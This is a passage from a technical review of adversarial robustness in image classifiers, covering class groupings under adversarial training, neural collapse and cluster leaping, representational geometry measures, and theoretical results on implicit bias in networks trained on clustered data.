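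On this account, the blocks are a by-product of robust training and partly reflect a loss of finer distinctions. The drop in clean accuracy from 39.53% to 29.21% is consistent with this. The calculation is exact only for linear classifiers, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces the groups in deep networks.

A linear network that is wrong on 71% of images also shows the blocks. This weakens Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the blocks suggest robust networks extract more meaningful features. A linear network can only add up weighted pixel values, so it may be relying on colours and backgrounds.

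Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, show that backgrounds matter in deep networks. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, and after adversarial training the network confused digits that had the same background. In a test on CIFAR-10, they replaced the background of every cat picture with plain white. An adversarially trained network's accuracy on those pictures under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Some of the apparent similarity between classes may therefore come from their being photographed in similar places.

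### Strengthening the groups with a penalty

If grouping contributes to robustness, strengthening the groups should make a network more robust. Bai and colleagues rounded the cosines of an adversarially trained network to +1 or −1 to get the groups, then retrained the network from scratch with an added penalty. The penalty pulls the four vehicle class scores towards their average and the six animal class scores towards theirs, although the paper describes it as a penalty in feature space. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took only about 1% longer with the penalty.

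The table gives accuracy for the best version saved during training and for the final one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, best version | 84.20% | 50.12% | 46.58% |
| With penalty, best version | 85.43% | 52.54% | 47.21% |
| Adversarial, final version | 84.27% | 46.50% | 41.90% |
| With penalty, final version | 85.53% | 47.78% | 43.21% |

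Under AutoAttack, the strongest test, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.63 points for the best version and 1.31 for the final one. Bai and colleagues cite the larger gain as evidence that grouping improves robustness, but most of the benefit seems to come from better ordinary classification. Clean accuracy also rose by more than 1.2 points, and an image misclassified without an attack can't count towards robust accuracy. Of the images that each best version classified correctly without an attack, AutoAttack left 55.3% correct both with and without the penalty. For the final versions, the penalty raised this share from 49.7% to 50.5%. The penalty also raised a standard network's clean accuracy from 92.75% to 93.54%.

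Five repeats of the 20-step attack gave nearly the same results, but they used the same trained networks, so they don't show how much the gain would vary between training runs. A more direct test would be to add the penalty to standard training and then attack the network. Bai and colleagues report only the clean accuracy for that case. Other clustering losses act directly on the features and are designed to separate every class.

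### Recognising unseen members of a group

A network that has learned the groups should also place new kinds of object in them. Bai and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained networks on some of the classes in each chosen group, then tested them on images from the remaining classes. For example, a network trained on four kinds of fish had to recognise the fifth as a fish. Adversarial training used a small perturbation limit of 2/255.

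The table gives the share of images from unseen classes that a ResNet-18 assigned to the right group. The image counts follow from the 100 images per class in CIFAR-100's test set.

| Groups | Images | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, flowers, electrical devices, people | 400 | 80.75% | 82.50% | 84.75% |
| Four random groups | 400 | 61.75% | 63.00% | 64.75% |
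| Five groups, one unseen class each | 500 | 63.00% | 68.40% | 70.20% |
| Five groups, two unseen classes each | 1,000 | 59.40% | 59.60% | 60.20% |
| Six groups | 600 | 56.50% | 56.83% | 60.66% |
| Four groups of animals | 400 | 30.25% | 28.00% | 28.75% |

Adversarial training helped in five of the six tests, and adding the penalty then helped in all six, but most of the differences are small. In the first row, the adversarially trained network beat the standard one by seven images out of 400, and in the fourth by two out of 1,000. The largest gain, in the third row, was 27 images out of 500. The tests also share several groups, so their results are not independent.

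The results depend on how different the groups are. Bai and colleagues chose the first set to be as varied as possible, and both networks did well on it. The last set had four groups of animals, such as large carnivores and small mammals. The standard network slightly outperformed the adversarially trained one on it, but neither did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

More robustness didn't improve transfer either. On the four random groups, raising the adversarial training limit from 2/255 to 3/255 lowered the share from 63.00% to 60.25%, below the standard network's 61.75%. Both limits are well below the usual 8/255. These tests are therefore evidence that mild adversarial training helps modestly when the groups are very different.

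### Separating groups and separating classes

Telling animals from vehicles is only a small part of classifying CIFAR-10. A network that always did this correctly, but guessed the class within each group, would be right 20% of the time. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the boundaries between classes in the same group, where adversarially trained networks are weakest.

Tian and colleagues recorded the labels that an adversarially trained network gave to 1,000 attacked cat pictures. It labelled 262 as cats, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and only 97 as vehicles. So 87% of the wrong labels were other animals, compared with 56% if the errors had been spread evenly over the other nine classes. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern, with attacks almost never causing a vehicle to be labelled as an animal.

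Robust accuracy therefore varies greatly between classes. Zhi and colleagues report 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats in the same adversarially trained ResNet-18. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, trace much of this variation to how close a class is to its neighbours. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second, even though the cat pictures were the same.

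Lee and colleagues also measured distances between class centres in networks trained with TRADES. Classes whose centres were further from the others on average tended to have higher robust accuracy, while the spread of images within a class had no clear relation to robust accuracy. This goes against the idea that bringing related classes together makes them robust. Being far from the truck class does little to make cat images robust if the dog class is close. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only ten classes.

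### The classes just across the boundary

Paiton and colleagues' boundary measurements seem to contradict the grouping. They also recorded which class lay across the boundary along each image's 50 perpendicular directions. They summarised the variety of these classes with the entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of crossings that lead to class j. Entropy is zero if every crossing leads to the same class, and highest if the crossings are spread evenly over all nine other classes. The table gives the average for each class of image, in both designs they tested.

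| Class of image | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
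| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the classes near an image become more varied and match its meaning less closely. The WideResNet gives weaker support, since entropy rose for only six classes, one of them by 0.01, and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cat. The average rise over all classes was 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and 0.07 in the WideResNet. Each figure comes from ten images and one training run.

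Entropy measures how evenly the crossings are spread, regardless of which classes they lead to. A cat picture with half its crossings to dog and half to deer has the same entropy as one with half to truck and half to ship. Entropy can also be high when the grouping is strong. The errors on Tian and colleagues' attacked cat pictures included all nine other classes and had an entropy of 1.84 (using natural logarithms), although 87% of them were to other animals.

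Paiton and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used. If it was the natural one, the ResNet-50's entropy of 1.97 for cats is above ln 5 = 1.61, the maximum possible if every crossing led to one of the five other animal classes, so some crossings must lead to vehicles. But as many as 87% could lead to animals. The rise in entropy is therefore compatible with the groups that Bai and colleagues found.

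The two studies also look at different things. A class centre averages thousands of images and shows where the class lies as a whole. Paiton and colleagues started from single images and gave the fiftieth crossing as much weight as the first, although an attacker looking for the smallest change would use only the first. Tian and colleagues show that other classes can lie close behind the nearest one. They took 200 cat pictures that an attack had made the network classify as dogs and retrained the network without the dog class. The new network withstood the attack on 119 of the pictures but still failed on the other 81.

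Flatter boundaries could raise the entropy by themselves. If the boundary between cat and dog is a plane, no direction perpendicular to the shortest route reaches it, so the search must then find a different class, however closely cats and dogs are related. If the boundary bends around the image, many perpendicular directions reach it, so the search can find the same class repeatedly. Since adversarial training flattens the boundary, some of the extra variety may come from the search method rather than from a change in which classes are closest.

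Paiton and colleagues also note that image changes that fool the adversarially trained network often look more meaningful, even when the new class isn't closely related to the old one. In their examples, ships that the network labels as cars have gained wheel-like shapes.

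## Whether altered images stay in their cluster

Class centres show where clean images lie in feature space, but an attacked image's features can land elsewhere. Clusters protect a classifier only if small pixel changes leave an image in its own class's cluster. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that standard networks form very tight clusters, but attacks easily move images out of them.

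### Neural collapse

A large enough network eventually classifies every training image correctly. Its loss is still above zero, because it could give the correct labels more probability, so people usually keep training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied this late phase in three types of network on seven datasets and found a common pattern, which it named neural collapse. The features of all training images in a class converge towards the class mean. The class means spread out until they are equally far from the overall mean and from each other. The last layer's weight vector for each class aligns with that class's mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

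This even arrangement is a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). This is the widest angle that all pairs can share, and for ten classes it is 96.4 degrees. Since every pair of classes is equally far apart, full collapse leaves no groups of related classes. The blocks of animals and vehicles that Bai and colleagues found must therefore come from networks or images for which collapse was incomplete.

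Papyan and colleagues expected the simplex to make networks more robust. They considered Gaussian noise added directly to the features, with class means at most 1 from the centre. No other arrangement's error rate falls faster as this noise gets weaker. With ten classes, the means are √(20/9) ≈ 1.49 apart, and each is about 0.75 from the nearest boundary plane. But an attacker changes pixels, and the definition of neural collapse does not limit the feature map's Lipschitz constant, so the guaranteed tolerance to pixel changes could still be tiny.

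They also measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change to an image that alters the network's label. For each of 21 combinations of network and dataset, they attacked 100 test images and divided the length of the change by the length of the image. Between the first pass through the data with essentially no training errors and the last pass, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the gain. These results also don't show that collapse caused the rise, because the extra training changes every layer of the network.

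### Jumping between tight clusters

Su and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They trained for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the clusters to collapse, and throughout tracked five measures that all reach zero in a fully collapsed network. In the table, m_c is the mean of class c minus the overall mean, and w_c is the last layer's weight vector for that class.

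| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Images of a class share one point | tr(Σ_B† Σ_W) |
| Class means are equally far from the centre | standard deviation of ‖m_c‖ across classes |
| Class means are at equal, maximal angles | average of \|cos(m_c, m_c′) + 1/(C − 1)\| over pairs of classes |
| Weights point towards class means | √( Σ_c ‖ w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ ‖² ) |
| The network picks the nearest class mean | share of images where it picks another class |

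In the first measure, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which ignores directions in which the class means don't vary. With only one feature, the measure would be the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Doubling every feature therefore leaves the measure unchanged, and it can be very small even if the network greatly amplifies changes in the pixels.

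On clean training images, the standard networks collapsed as expected. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the measures. On CIFAR-10, this noise moves an image about as far, in Euclidean distance, as an attacker can by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. A ten-step attack with that limit reduced accuracy to 0%, and the attacked images, grouped by their true class, no longer formed tight clusters or a simplex.

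Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them. The mean of each group lay in almost the same direction from the centre as the mean of the clean images in that class. The attacks had moved images from their own cluster towards another, rather than scattering them at random. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. The new groups were looser than the clean clusters, and their means lay at varying distances from the centre.

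An ordinary attack produces some wrong labels far more often than others, which distorts the collapse measures. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on. The attack succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups again formed nearly equal, maximal angles, close to those of the clean simplex, but they lay at unequal distances from the centre.

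The leap is partly expected from a targeted attack, which raises the target class's score. In a collapsed network, that score rises fastest in the direction of the class's mean. The ordinary attack is more informative because it only lowers the probability of the true label, so it could have left the features between clusters. Smaller attacks, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255, disrupted the clusters less than attacks with a limit of 8/255.

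These jumps show how much a standard network can amplify small changes. According to measurements by Kienitz and colleagues, the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 2.75 apart in pixel space. The attacks changed images by at most 1.74, yet moved them from one class's cluster to the direction of another's.

Tight clusters of clean images are therefore not enough to make a network robust. The standard networks clustered clean images almost perfectly but had 0% accuracy when those same images were attacked. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on training networks with a clustering loss, draws the same conclusion from this work and treats robustness and the compactness of clean features as separate questions.

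### Clusters after adversarial training

Adversarial training also produced neural collapse, for both clean and attacked training images. Su and colleagues trained these networks until they classified all training images correctly with and without an attack. The class means of the attacked images pointed in the same directions as those of the clean images, so the two simplices coincided. The attacked images were more spread out around their class means than the clean ones. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean was therefore also robust on the training images.

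During training, the angle between the clean and attacked class means first grew and then shrank. Su and colleagues suggest that the network at first had no clear clusters for an attack to move images out of. Attacks became more successful as clusters formed, until further training brought the attacked images back to their own class.

This alignment partly follows from the network's perfect robust accuracy on its training images, so it is limited evidence about what causes that robustness. A network that correctly classifies every attacked training image with high confidence must keep those images' features on the right side of the boundary planes, so they cannot sit in another class's cluster. The result does show that the robustness takes a simple form, with the clean and attacked images of each class sharing one tight region.

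TRADES, another robust training method, did not lead to neural collapse. Both the ordinary loss on clean images and the TRADES penalty fell towards zero, but the collapse measures stayed about ten times as large as with adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness either. In tests by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, TRADES with a strong penalty had slightly higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images than ordinary adversarial training. But a network without collapse can still have clusters. TRADES may keep images of a class together in a looser group, so this result shows only that the extreme form of clustering is unnecessary.

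The collapse also largely disappears on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that in standard networks, test images don't collapse the way training images do, and describes settings where tighter training clusters go with worse test performance. Su and colleagues confirmed the lack of collapse on test images and found even less collapse after robust training. Their robust networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, so the attacked images could not form one clean cluster per class. Aligned clusters on training images therefore do not guarantee robustness on new ones.

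### Where clean and altered images separate

Su and colleagues computed the collapse measures after each of the ResNet's five main stages and each of the VGG network's eight convolution blocks. Clean images became steadily more clustered from layer to layer, though more slowly in adversarially trained networks. In standard networks, attacked images were as clustered as clean ones in the early layers, and the amount of clustering diverged only in the later layers.

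To see whether the early clusters still contained the right labels, Su and colleagues built a classifier at each layer that assigns an image to the class whose clean training images have the nearest mean. In the early layers of standard networks, this classifier correctly labeled about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in both the training and test sets, although the whole network got none of the attacked training images right. The early layers of adversarially trained networks did worse, but the comparison isn't fair because the attack was different for each network.

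The 40% figure probably overstates how robust the early layers are. The attack was designed to fool the whole network, not a classifier attached to an early layer, so it resembles a transferred attack. Networks trained with noisy mixup, for example, withstood transferred attacks far better than direct ones. A proper test would require computing a new attack on each early-layer classifier. The current result shows that a change chosen to fool the whole network has its main effect in the later layers.

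*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found a similar contrast using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images in one set of activations matches that in another. Clean and altered images had clearly different activations in standard networks but very similar ones in adversarially trained networks, including those trained without labels. The paper also reports that making these activations more similar improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. This supports the view that keeping altered images near their originals matters more than how tightly the clean images cluster.

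### The cloud around a single image

A network's features for many slightly altered copies of one photograph form a small cloud. If the cloud grows from layer to layer, the network is amplifying the pixel changes. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and colleagues measured such clouds for 100 ImageNet pictures, with 50 altered copies of each. They compared two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained, with two noisy networks. The noisy networks begin with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and add fresh random noise to the filters' output every time they process an image.

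They defined a cloud's width as R√D, where R is its radius and D its effective number of dimensions. Both are calculated from the points that matter most for separating the clouds with a plane, which is harder when the clouds are wide. A cloud with radius 1 and four effective dimensions is as wide as one with radius 0.5 and sixteen.

When pixels were changed by up to 8/255, the clouds stayed roughly the same width through the layers of the adversarially trained network but grew in the standard network. They also grew in the noisy networks, which are still more robust than the standard one, so a network can gain some robustness without keeping each image's cloud small.

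Dapello and colleagues also grouped images into larger clouds, one for each of 50 classes. Under weak attacks of up to 1/255, the clouds widened fastest in the standard network, more slowly in the noisy networks, and slowest in the adversarially trained one. Attacks also made the centres of different clouds more similar. Both changes make classes harder to separate, and they were smaller in the more robust networks.

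The noisy networks seem to get part of their robustness from overlap between their responses to clean and attacked images. Noise changes the features every time, so even an unaltered image produces a cloud of points instead of a single point. If a small attack moves the features only within this cloud, later layers have little information to tell the attacked image from the clean one. To test this, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's responses to an image from its responses to altered copies. The classifier did worse on weaker attacks, which means their clouds overlapped more with the clean image's.

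They found the same effect with capacity, a measure of how many clouds a plane can separate per feature dimension. It reaches its maximum of 2 when every cloud is a single point. In the first noisy network, noise alone reduced the capacity for clean images to 0.13 at the noisy layer and 0.91 at the last layer before the output. Weak attacks hardly reduced it further.

More noise does not always help, because it also makes different classes overlap. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise made clean and altered copies of the same image harder to tell apart, but also widened the class clouds and lowered accuracy on clean images. The best noise level for attacked images balances these effects. Noise also changes what the network learns. In similar networks for recognising spoken words, training with noise improved robustness even when Dapello and colleagues turned the noise off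 for testing, and the networks' geometry then resembled that of an adversarially trained network.

These measurements describe typical stretching better than worst-case stretching. Dapello and colleagues generated the clouds around single images with one-step attacks from random starting points, because longer attacks often produced the same altered image repeatedly. Random changes not designed to fool the network gave similar results. A network could have narrow clouds by this measure and still be vulnerable in a few directions that the samples missed.

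### Ranking networks by how far attacks move images

If robustness means keeping altered images near their originals, the distance they move might help compare defences. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tried this with 48 small networks in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* and found that ranking by distance could reverse the ranking by accuracy. Much of this reversal comes from comparing attacks of unequal strength.

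Each network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and learned from 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks, at one of five limits, with three random starts for each combination. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the attacks changed the image by:

- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method): ε · sign(g)
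- ℓ2 attack: ε · g / ‖g‖₂
- ℓ∞ attack: ε · g / ‖g‖∞

Ismalej and colleagues then attacked 1,000 test images and recorded the features before the output layer. They measured displacement as the average distance between an image and its altered copy, divided by the median distance between two clean images. They also measured neighbour recovery, the share of altered images whose original was among their ten nearest clean images.

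Among the adversarially trained networks, those trained on the ℓ∞ attack had the largest displacement at the three largest limits (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233, averaged over all three attacks) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30). They look the most robust if judged by accuracy, because they had the smallest drop under the attack they were trained on. The networks trained with FGSM moved images least.

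The table shows why the accuracy ranking is misleading. It gives results at the second-largest limit, where ε is 16/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack and 1 for the ℓ2 attack. The last three columns give the drop from clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Drop under FGSM | Drop under ℓ2 attack | Drop under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
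| FGSM | 90.7% | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 attack | 91.6% | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 90.9% | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| *Average ℓ2 length of attack* | – | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

When all the networks face the same attack, the ℓ∞-trained one does worst of the three defences in every column. The same is true at the other two of the three largest limits. The ℓ∞-trained network is then the weakest defence by both accuracy and displacement. It lost only 8.9 points under its own attack, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained network and 22.0 for the ℓ2-trained one under theirs, but the ℓ∞ attack is so weak that even the standard network lost only 12.7 points.

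The ℓ∞ attack is weak because it scales the gradient so that only the largest entry reaches the limit ε. Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (4, 2, 1) and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1, which raises a linear loss by 0.7. The ℓ∞ attack changes the pixels by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which raises the loss by 0.525. Real gradients have many small entries, so the ℓ∞ attack's changes were about a quarter as long as FGSM's. The ℓ∞ attacks described elsewhere, such as the one Mądry and colleagues use, move pixels by the sign of the gradient and so resemble FGSM more closely.

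The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks also both follow the direction of the gradient and differ only in length, so training on the ℓ∞ attack is much like training on a shorter ℓ2 attack. At the second-largest limit, the ℓ∞ attack had an average length of 0.32, close to the 0.38 of the ℓ2 attack at the next limit down. Networks trained and tested on these two attacks had almost the same clean accuracy, 90.9% and 90.8%, and lost 8.9 and 11.2 points when attacked. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with the same nominal limit differ in difficulty, and suggest matching them by actual size in future work.

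The two measures still differ somewhat under the same attack. With FGSM at the largest limit, training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but reduced the accuracy drop by only 16%, from 85.6 to 72.1 points. Training on FGSM reduced displacement by 50% and the accuracy drop by 62%. Such differences are expected because accuracy depends on whether an image crosses a boundary, while displacement also includes movement that leaves the label unchanged.

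No adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the standard one in any of the 45 combinations of training method, attack and limit. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that adversarial training keeps altered images closer to their own class. However, these small networks could misclassify an image without it moving all the way to another cluster. Under FGSM at the second-largest limit, the standard network's displacement was only 0.26, about a quarter of the typical distance between two clean images, but its accuracy fell to 29.6%.

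The main results also depend on how Ismalej and colleagues represented the features. They first compressed the 64 features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a visualisation method that links each image to its altered copy and preserves distances only approximately. For the standard network in the same FGSM test, neighbour recovery was 0.25 after compression but 0.87 in the original 64 dimensions. Much of the apparent loss of neighbours therefore came from the compression, and most altered images were still near their originals even when the network misclassified them.

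All three attacks take a single step, which can make a network look far more robust than it is, as happened with the standard ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested. Attacks with more steps could change the accuracy and displacement of the small MNIST networks, and perhaps the order of the defences. Single-step training can also be unstable with large limits. At the largest limit, the FGSM-trained networks' clean accuracy fell to 85.9%, below that of the standard networks. Results from MNIST digits and networks this small are also weak evidence about photographs and deep networks, on which Ismalej and colleagues have yet to test their measures.

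## What can be proved when the data form clusters

The effect of clusters in a trained network is hard to separate from everything else that training changes. Proofs about artificial data avoid this problem because the clusters are built into the data. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that a small network trained in the standard way on well-separated clusters classifies new inputs correctly but fails under small, deliberately chosen changes to them, even though a much more robust network of the same kind exists.

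### The data and the network

The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a fixed label yⱼ, either +1 or −1. Each input comes from a randomly chosen cluster and equals its centre plus Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each of the d values. The centres must be nearly at right angles to each other. The exact condition is

k · (p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10

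where p is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different centres. The number of clusters, their overlap and the noise must therefore all be small relative to d.

The clusters need not be tight. At σ = 1, the noise vectors are about as long as the cluster centres, and two inputs from the same cluster are typically 1.4√d apart, compared with 2√d for inputs from different clusters.

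The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

and its answer is the sign of N(x). It trains on unaltered inputs by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters per label and all centres exactly perpendicular. Each centre has length 100. Let μ₊ be the average of the positive centres and μ₋ the average of the negative ones, and consider a network that compares an input with these two averages:

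f(x) = ReLU(μ₊·x) − ReLU(μ₋·x)

At a positive centre, μ₋·x is 0 and μ₊·x is 10,000 / 50 = 200, because the other 49 positive centres contribute nothing. The score is therefore 200. Its steepest slope is the length of μ₊ − μ₋, which is √(200 + 200) = 20. A change of length 200 / 20 = 10, or √(d/k), is enough to cause a tie.

That change subtracts a hundredth of every positive centre and adds a hundredth of every negative one. Each of these 100 pieces has length 1 and lowers the score by 2. The altered input is only 10 from its own centre and about 140 from the nearest centre with the other label, so the attack works without moving the input near another cluster.

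A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest centre is much more robust. The centres are 100√2 ≈ 141 apart, so it tolerates any change shorter than about 70.

Random noise does not reveal this difference. At σ = 1 the noise has a length of about 100, but it typically shifts the averaging network's score by no more than about 20, far less than the lead of 200. By the formula for a flat boundary, the error rate on noisy copies would reach 1% only at σ = 4.3, where the noise has a length of about 430. A network trained on clustered data can therefore tolerate large random noise but only small chosen changes.

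In this example the flatter boundary is less robust. The averaging network's boundary near the inputs is the plane where μ₊·x = μ₋·x, while the nearest-centre boundary consists of many flat pieces that meet at angles. No single plane can be robust to changes longer than 10 at every centre. Such a plane would have to separate the classes and stay more than 10 from every centre. It would then also be more than 10 from the averages μ₊ and μ₋, which lie on opposite sides of it and are only 20 apart.

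### What standard training finds

Frei and colleagues first construct a robust network with one hidden unit per cluster and parameters vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 4μⱼ/d and bⱼ = −2. The negative bias keeps each unit inactive except on inputs from its own cluster. For large enough d, almost every input keeps its label under any change of length up to √d / 8.

They then prove two results about the networks that training reaches. With at least k ln² d training inputs, which is enough to include every cluster, the network classifies new inputs correctly with a probability as close to 1 as desired when d is large. But a single vector

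z = η Σⱼ yⱼ μⱼ

with η a positive number, changes the network's answer on almost every input when subtracted from positive inputs and added to negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d / (c²k)), where c is the share of clusters with the rarer label. If both labels are common, the trained network's tolerance is therefore smaller than the best possible by a factor that grows like √k. With only a few clusters, the theorem does not show a meaningful gap.

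The same z works against every network that training could reach, regardless of its starting weights or number of hidden units. This matches the universal perturbations and transferred attacks seen in real networks.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem about where gradient flow ends up. Once the average training loss falls below 1/n, with n training inputs, the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

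minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

Here θ denotes all the weights and biases. Under those conditions, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Frei and colleagues show that the units with positive vⱼ must together have a large component along every positive centre, and the units with negative vⱼ must together have one along every negative centre. A change along z affects all k components at once, so the score changes quickly even though each component changes only a little.

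The training data contain enough information to build a robust classifier. When the clusters are very tight (σ = 1/√d), a nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates input changes of order √d. Training leads the network to a less robust solution, a tendency researchers call implicit bias because the loss does not specify it.

### Why gradient descent averages the centres

Gradient descent learns a network close to the averaging network in the example. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for exactly perpendicular centres, with σ = 1 and small random starting weights. They fixed the vⱼ and trained only the hidden units' weights and biases. After a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive unit are nearly a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative units and centres. The trained network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly,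 but an attack whose length is a large enough multiple of √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all inputs.

The starting weights are so small that the first update largely determines which inputs switch each unit on. After that update, every positive training input switches on every positive unit. Each later step adds a small multiple of each of these inputs to the unit's weights, in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that input's score improves. Li and colleagues show that the scores of different training inputs stay nearly equal, so the multiples do too. Because the clusters contain similar numbers of inputs, every cluster centre contributes about equally to the unit's weights, and no unit specialises in one cluster.

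The proof requires d to be at least a constant times k¹⁰, and the number of training inputs to be at least a constant times k⁷. Averaging seems to occur at much smaller values too, since a simulation with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training inputs produced it. It still occurred with 50,000 inputs. It did depend on a small learning rate and small starting weights, but larger values might not make the network robust, because the theorem by Frei and colleagues covers any starting weights if training continues indefinitely.

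### Labels for individual clusters

Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can solve the problem. They trained a network to predict which cluster an input came from, then added up its probabilities for the positive clusters and for the negative ones to classify the input as positive or negative. With these labels, gradient descent matched each unit to a single cluster centre, and the classifier tolerated input changes of order √d, the best possible order.

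The proof guarantees a distance of √d / 10. In the worked example this is 10, no better than the averaging network, so the proof guarantees an advantage only with more than 100 clusters. The classifier's actual tolerance is larger. If each unit's weights are an exact multiple of one centre, it approaches 70 as training increases the scores.

Detailed labels do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues describe another network that identifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, although each unit's weights still include the sum of all centres with the same two-way label. An input change of order √(d/k) makes this network misclassify. The improvement therefore depends both on the labels and on which accurate network gradient descent finds.

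To test the idea on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network. When they trained this small network on the two merged labels, its weights aligned about equally with the average features of all five classes in a group. With the ten original labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with one class. This confirms that averaging can happen on real features, but the clusters came from the ResNet, which had already learned to separate the ten classes.

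They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, on the merged CIFAR-10 task and on telling even from odd handwritten digits. In both cases, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-way task than networks trained with two labels. This is better evidence that detailed labels help deep networks, though it does not show that they help by preventing averaging.

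CIFAR-10 classifiers are normally trained with ten labels, and ordinary networks trained this way are still far from robust. If averaging also explains this weakness, the hidden clusters must lie within the ten classes, and the remedy would require labels for those clusters.

### Changing the activation function

The outcome also depends on the network's design. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced each ReLU unit's output with

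ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A larger p therefore weakens a unit's response to inputs that point away from its weights, which encourages each unit to align with one cluster during training.

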